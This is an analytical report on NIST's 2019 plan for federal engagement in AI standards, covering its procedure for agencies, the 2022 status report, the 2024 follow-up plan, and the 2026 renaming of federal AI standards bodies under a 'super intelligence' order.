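The fifth step takes the most work because the agency has to coordinate with other agencies that have similar needs, choose how deeply to get involved, pick an effort to join, and find and train staff. In the July draft, NIST told agencies to take part only if no appropriate standard existed. The final wording also covers cases where existing standards fall short. This change was useful because many of the standards NIST counted as available had been written for other technologies.

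NIST's main example of an agency that was ahead is the Department of Transportation. In a report on automated vehicles, the department had described how AI might affect transport and proposed voluntary consensus standards as one way to support automated driving. This completed the first step of the procedure. The department would next check which existing standards it could use, such as those for wireless links between vehicles, and then send engineers to committees working on the missing ones. NIST also praised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had proposed a way to regulate medical software that changes as it learns. NIST warned that an agency that has not worked out its needs cannot make good use of its standards work, let alone lead any.

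To choose among standards efforts, an agency applies five tests. It should give priority to efforts that are:

- consensus-based, with clear terms that everyone involved understands and decisions by general agreement;
- inclusive and accessible, with a balance of users, developers and vendors, and with room for ethicists, economists and lawyers;
- multi-path, meaning that they draw on both traditional and new kinds of standards organisation;
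- open and transparent, with accessible rules and time for feedback;
- likely to produce globally relevant and non-discriminatory standards, which do not act as trade barriers or lock in particular products.

Consensus, balance and openness were already among the attributes that OMB required of a voluntary consensus process. The less familiar multi-path test reflects advice from IEEE, which argued that formal standards bodies provide stability, industry consortia cope better with rapid change, and open-source projects bring in a wider community. This test can conflict with the others. A consortium of a few companies may work quickly because few parties have to agree, but it will then probably do badly on openness and balance. NIST does not rank the tests, so an agency has to settle such conflicts itself.

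The plan describes four levels of involvement. An agency that is monitoring follows a standard as it develops. An agency that is participating comments on drafts and contributes in other ways, perhaps as an observer on the committee. An agency that is influencing builds relationships with the main companies and foreign participants, and persuades them through expertise and discussion. Leading is the highest level, at which an agency's staff might convene a group, edit a standard, act as the liaison between two committees or sit on a standards body's board.

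NIST recommends that agencies get involved early, but it gives no rule for matching a level of involvement to a standard. All four levels, including monitoring, need qualified federal employees or contractors. Some agencies face legal limits on what they can share, for instance because their information is classified. NIST expected these agencies to contribute where they could and to consider giving priority to the finished standards.

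### Why NIST named no standards bodies

The president asked NIST which standards bodies (SDOs) agencies should join, but the final plan "intentionally does not single out any individual SDO". NIST explained that federal policy lets each agency decide where to take part based on its own needs, and that new and existing organisations keep starting projects in this fast-moving field. An appendix lists many bodies and their AI work, but NIST warned that any such list is current only at the time it is compiled.

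The July draft did not contain the sentence about not singling out a body. In comments on that draft, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2019) had asked NIST to propose specific venues for international engagement, or at least to provide a timeframe or process for selecting them. Like NIST, CSET was concerned about American companies' access to foreign markets, but it also argued that American leadership could reduce global risk by creating a shared understanding of trustworthy AI. NIST may have added its explanation in response. But it set no timeframe, and the five tests cannot have been the process CSET wanted, because the draft already contained versions of all five.

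NIST's reasons are strongest for vertical standards, because a transport regulator and a medical regulator need different committees and each knows its own sector better than NIST does. They are weaker for horizontal standards, because agencies' interests overlap more and SC 42 was already the obvious international venue. An agency with only one person to spare would have benefited from being told so. NIST has since become more direct. In *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of slides from a March webinar, it says that "much of the action" is in SC 42, where it does most of its own AI standards work.

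CSET also thought agencies should concentrate on work that industry was unlikely to do alone. It expected companies to underinvest in safety standards because they were under pressure to release products quickly and the science was immature. It cited early private efforts such as MLPerf, a set of benchmarks, which had mostly dealt with interoperability and training speed rather than safety and security. It expected similar neglect wherever a standard depended on expensive and uncertain basic research.

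NIST recommended research on trustworthiness, including safety. But its five tests cover how a standards effort is run and whom the result might favour, not whether industry is neglecting the subject. An agency could therefore follow the procedure faithfully and still join a committee that had plenty of corporate support. The slow progress of safety standards since 2019 is consistent with CSET's prediction, but it is weak evidence for the commercial part of the argument because immature science alone could explain the delay.

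### The four recommendations and their results

Congress asked for a report on the status of the plan's recommendations, and NIST delivered it in March 2022. The table lists what agencies were asked to do alongside the results in that report.

| Recommendation | Main requests | Suggested leads | Results reported in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve knowledge, leadership and coordination in agencies | Appoint a standards coordinator; use existing standards; cite standards flexibly; train staff and give them a career path | A White House subcommittee on AI for the coordinator; OMB for compliance with federal policy; Commerce and the Office of Personnel Management for staff | A coordinator; a working group, from April 2021; a survey of agencies; a review of career paths |
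| Promote research on trustworthiness | Develop metrics and data sets; study how to manage risk | Commerce, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other research funders | NIST research on explainability, bias, security and user trust; NSF research institutes |
| Expand public-private partnerships | Take a larger part in standards work; open up federal data; support benchmarks and testbeds; study ethics across disciplines | Commerce for benchmarks; NSF and Commerce for ethics; none for the rest | Institutes with corporate partners; research grants; six workshops |
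| Engage internationally | Champion U.S. priorities; exchange information with like-minded countries; track foreign strategies | Commerce, State and Justice for exchanges and tracking; none for championing U.S. priorities | Work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI; cooperation with the United Kingdom; a planned study of China's role |

Where the plan suggested no lead agency, NIST asked all agencies with AI-related needs to consider what they could contribute. Two of the most important requests, to take a larger part in standards work "in targeted venues" and to champion American priorities abroad, had no suggested lead. So no particular agency was responsible for the deeper engagement that was the plan's main purpose, and NIST had also declined to say which venues to target.

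The first recommendation produced the clearest results. The White House subcommittee chose Elham Tabassi, one of the plan's four authors, as federal AI standards coordinator. A working group then began sharing information about agencies' needs and coordinating government positions on draft standards. It operates under the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy, which advises agencies on carrying out OMB's circular.

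Tabassi also sent agencies a questionnaire about their needs and their current role in standards work. NIST reported that nearly all of them considered AI relevant to their operations or missions, but that their direct participation in AI standards activities was "minimal". Some thought greater involvement would be valuable but lacked the resources for it. Agencies said strong participation needed support from senior leaders. Several also said their needs were very diverse, which made coordination difficult.

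The survey shows that the new coordinator and working group had not yet led to much direct work on standards. This is the most informative finding in the 2022 report because the plan was meant to increase that work. NIST did not say how many agencies had replied, how many people they had on standards committees or how either number compared with 2019, so the survey cannot show whether participation had risen from an even lower level.

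The staff shortage had not been solved either. The plan had asked for a "clear career development and promotion path" for people who work on AI standards, and the House Appropriations Committee told NIST to develop one, a fairly direct effect of the plan. By March 2022, NIST and the Office of Personnel Management were working on a new federal job category for AI and several departments were still reviewing their options, so employees could not yet count on years of committee work to help their careers.

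Many of the other results are activities that might eventually help standards. NIST ran or supported workshops on bias, explainability, measurement and other subjects, and published several reports on trustworthiness. NSF funded research institutes whose partners included Amazon, Google and Intel. Under the third recommendation, NIST counted a General Services Administration (GSA) tool that helps organisations plan their investment in AI, but NIST did not name any standards committee that an agency had joined as a result of the recommendation. A workshop is several stages away from a published standard, but the research may still have been worthwhile, since NIST considered the science too immature for some standards.

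It is also hard to credit the plan with everything in the report. NIST cited American support for the OECD's AI principles as an achievement in international engagement, but OECD members had adopted the principles before NIST finished the plan. NSF launched its institutes programme in October 2019, two months after the plan, so preparations probably began before it. Congress had separately ordered some of NIST's other work, including the AI Risk Management Framework.

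Later international activity fits the recommendation better. The United States became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts that runs practical projects, and it chaired an OECD network of experts. It also began a dialogue on AI research with the United Kingdom after the two countries signed a declaration in September 2020. These efforts could help friendly governments agree on what they want from standards, although SC 42's members don't vote through the OECD or the Global Partnership.

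In 2022 NIST was about to start a year-long study of China's role in international standards bodies over the previous ten years. It planned to examine the leadership posts China held, the quality of its contributions, and whether standards for emerging technologies were being designed to favour Chinese interests. It also planned to recommend ways to limit China's influence and strengthen American participation. The study was a sensible response to the request to track foreign strategies, but it came two and a half years after the plan raised the concern.

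### The 2024 plan and the end of its mandate

President Joe Biden asked for a new plan in an October 2023 executive order on AI, and NIST published it in July 2024. The new plan was for everyone in the United States with a stake in AI standards, including companies, universities and civil society groups, whereas the 2019 plan was for federal agencies. NIST said the new plan expanded on the priorities of the earlier one.

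Besides sorting topics into tiers, the new plan suggested lead agencies for each of the government's high-priority actions, which filled a gap in the 2019 plan. For example, it asked NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the FDA to assign resources to standards projects, encourage their experts to take part, and increase their capacity for standards work, including through staff incentives. The need to repeat the request from 2019 suggests that staffing was still a problem five years later.

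In 2019 NIST emphasised American economic and security needs and cooperation with like-minded countries. In 2024 it added training and support for participants from low- and middle-income countries, and translation of important documents. It did this partly because most standards are voluntary, and organisations will adopt them only if they find them useful. NIST thought that standards would spread more widely if people saw them as neutral between countries.

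The 2023 order gave NIST 180 days from the plan's publication to report to the president on the government's priority actions. That period ended in late January 2025, within days of President Trump revoking the order on 20 January. The revocation removed the instruction behind the plan, but NIST reissued the document in April 2025 with what it called "minor editorial updates". The new abstract no longer mentions the order, which the July 2024 abstract had quoted.

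The plan now serves as technical guidance, with no presidential order backing it. NIST's March 2026 slides still use the plan's three tiers of topics. A 2026 NIST report also cites the plan, and outlines a way to judge whether an AI standard achieves its goals by tracing the standard's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes before, during and after its development. The 2022 report to Congress would have been more useful if it had similarly distinguished activities from outcomes.

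### Who leads the work in late 2026

NIST still coordinates federal work on AI standards, but several names have changed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. According to *Super intelligence*, the main page of NIST's AI programme, NIST is adopting the term "super intelligence", or SI, in its communications, as the order directs. NIST applies the term to its work on scientific machine learning models, language models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), not only to systems that surpass people. Some NIST projects still have "AI" in their titles.

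The interagency group formed in 2021 is now called the Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence Standards. NIST's *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter*, updated on 18 November 2026, requires it to meet at least three times a year. Its duties, much the same as in 2022, are to help agencies share their positions on draft standards, encourage them to take part, and support NIST's role as federal coordinator. It cannot order an agency to send anyone to a committee.

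Within NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory coordinates the government's involvement and does much of the technical work. A separate centre deals with industry and evaluates advanced models. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In February 2026, under its previous name, the centre started an initiative to encourage industry-led standards for AI agents (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). According to NIST, it has also signed an agreement with GSA to support the evaluation of AI systems that the government is considering buying. This partly addresses several agencies' request for common procurement language in the 2022 survey.

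Several organizations share responsibility for engagement abroad. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the State and Commerce departments the lead in arguing, in diplomatic and standards bodies, for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Neither department casts the American vote at ISO and IEC, because ANSI remains the only U.S. representative there, as NIST notes. CAISI represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, and works with other NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

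This aim is harder to reconcile with the 2019 tests than the earlier language of leadership was. A country can lead a committee by providing good editors and evidence, and the resulting standard may still treat everyone fairly. But if other members believe the United States wants to dominate, they have more reason to distrust its technical proposals. If standards spread when people see them as neutral, as NIST argued in 2024, this distrust could slow the adoption of standards that American companies want.

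NIST is now active at several of the plan's four levels. In March 2026 it listed contributions to fifteen standards projects or series, fourteen of them in SC 42 or its joint groups. They include the amendment on generative AI, testing methods, and reliability assessment. NIST also provides the editor for a project on reporting AI incidents. This is modest progress since 2020, when SC 42 reappointed no American editors. But standards are part of NIST's basic mission, so its contributions are weak evidence about the agencies that reported minimal participation in 2022.

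NIST also influences standards in a way that the four levels do not quite cover. It uses public input to write "zero drafts", which it offers to standards bodies as starting texts. People had told NIST that AI standards were needed quickly and also needed a wider range of expertise, but a committee has difficulty meeting both demands at once. The first full draft, on the public documentation of AI models and data sets, came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September. A standards body that accepts the proposal can still change the text, so the private sector keeps its leading role.
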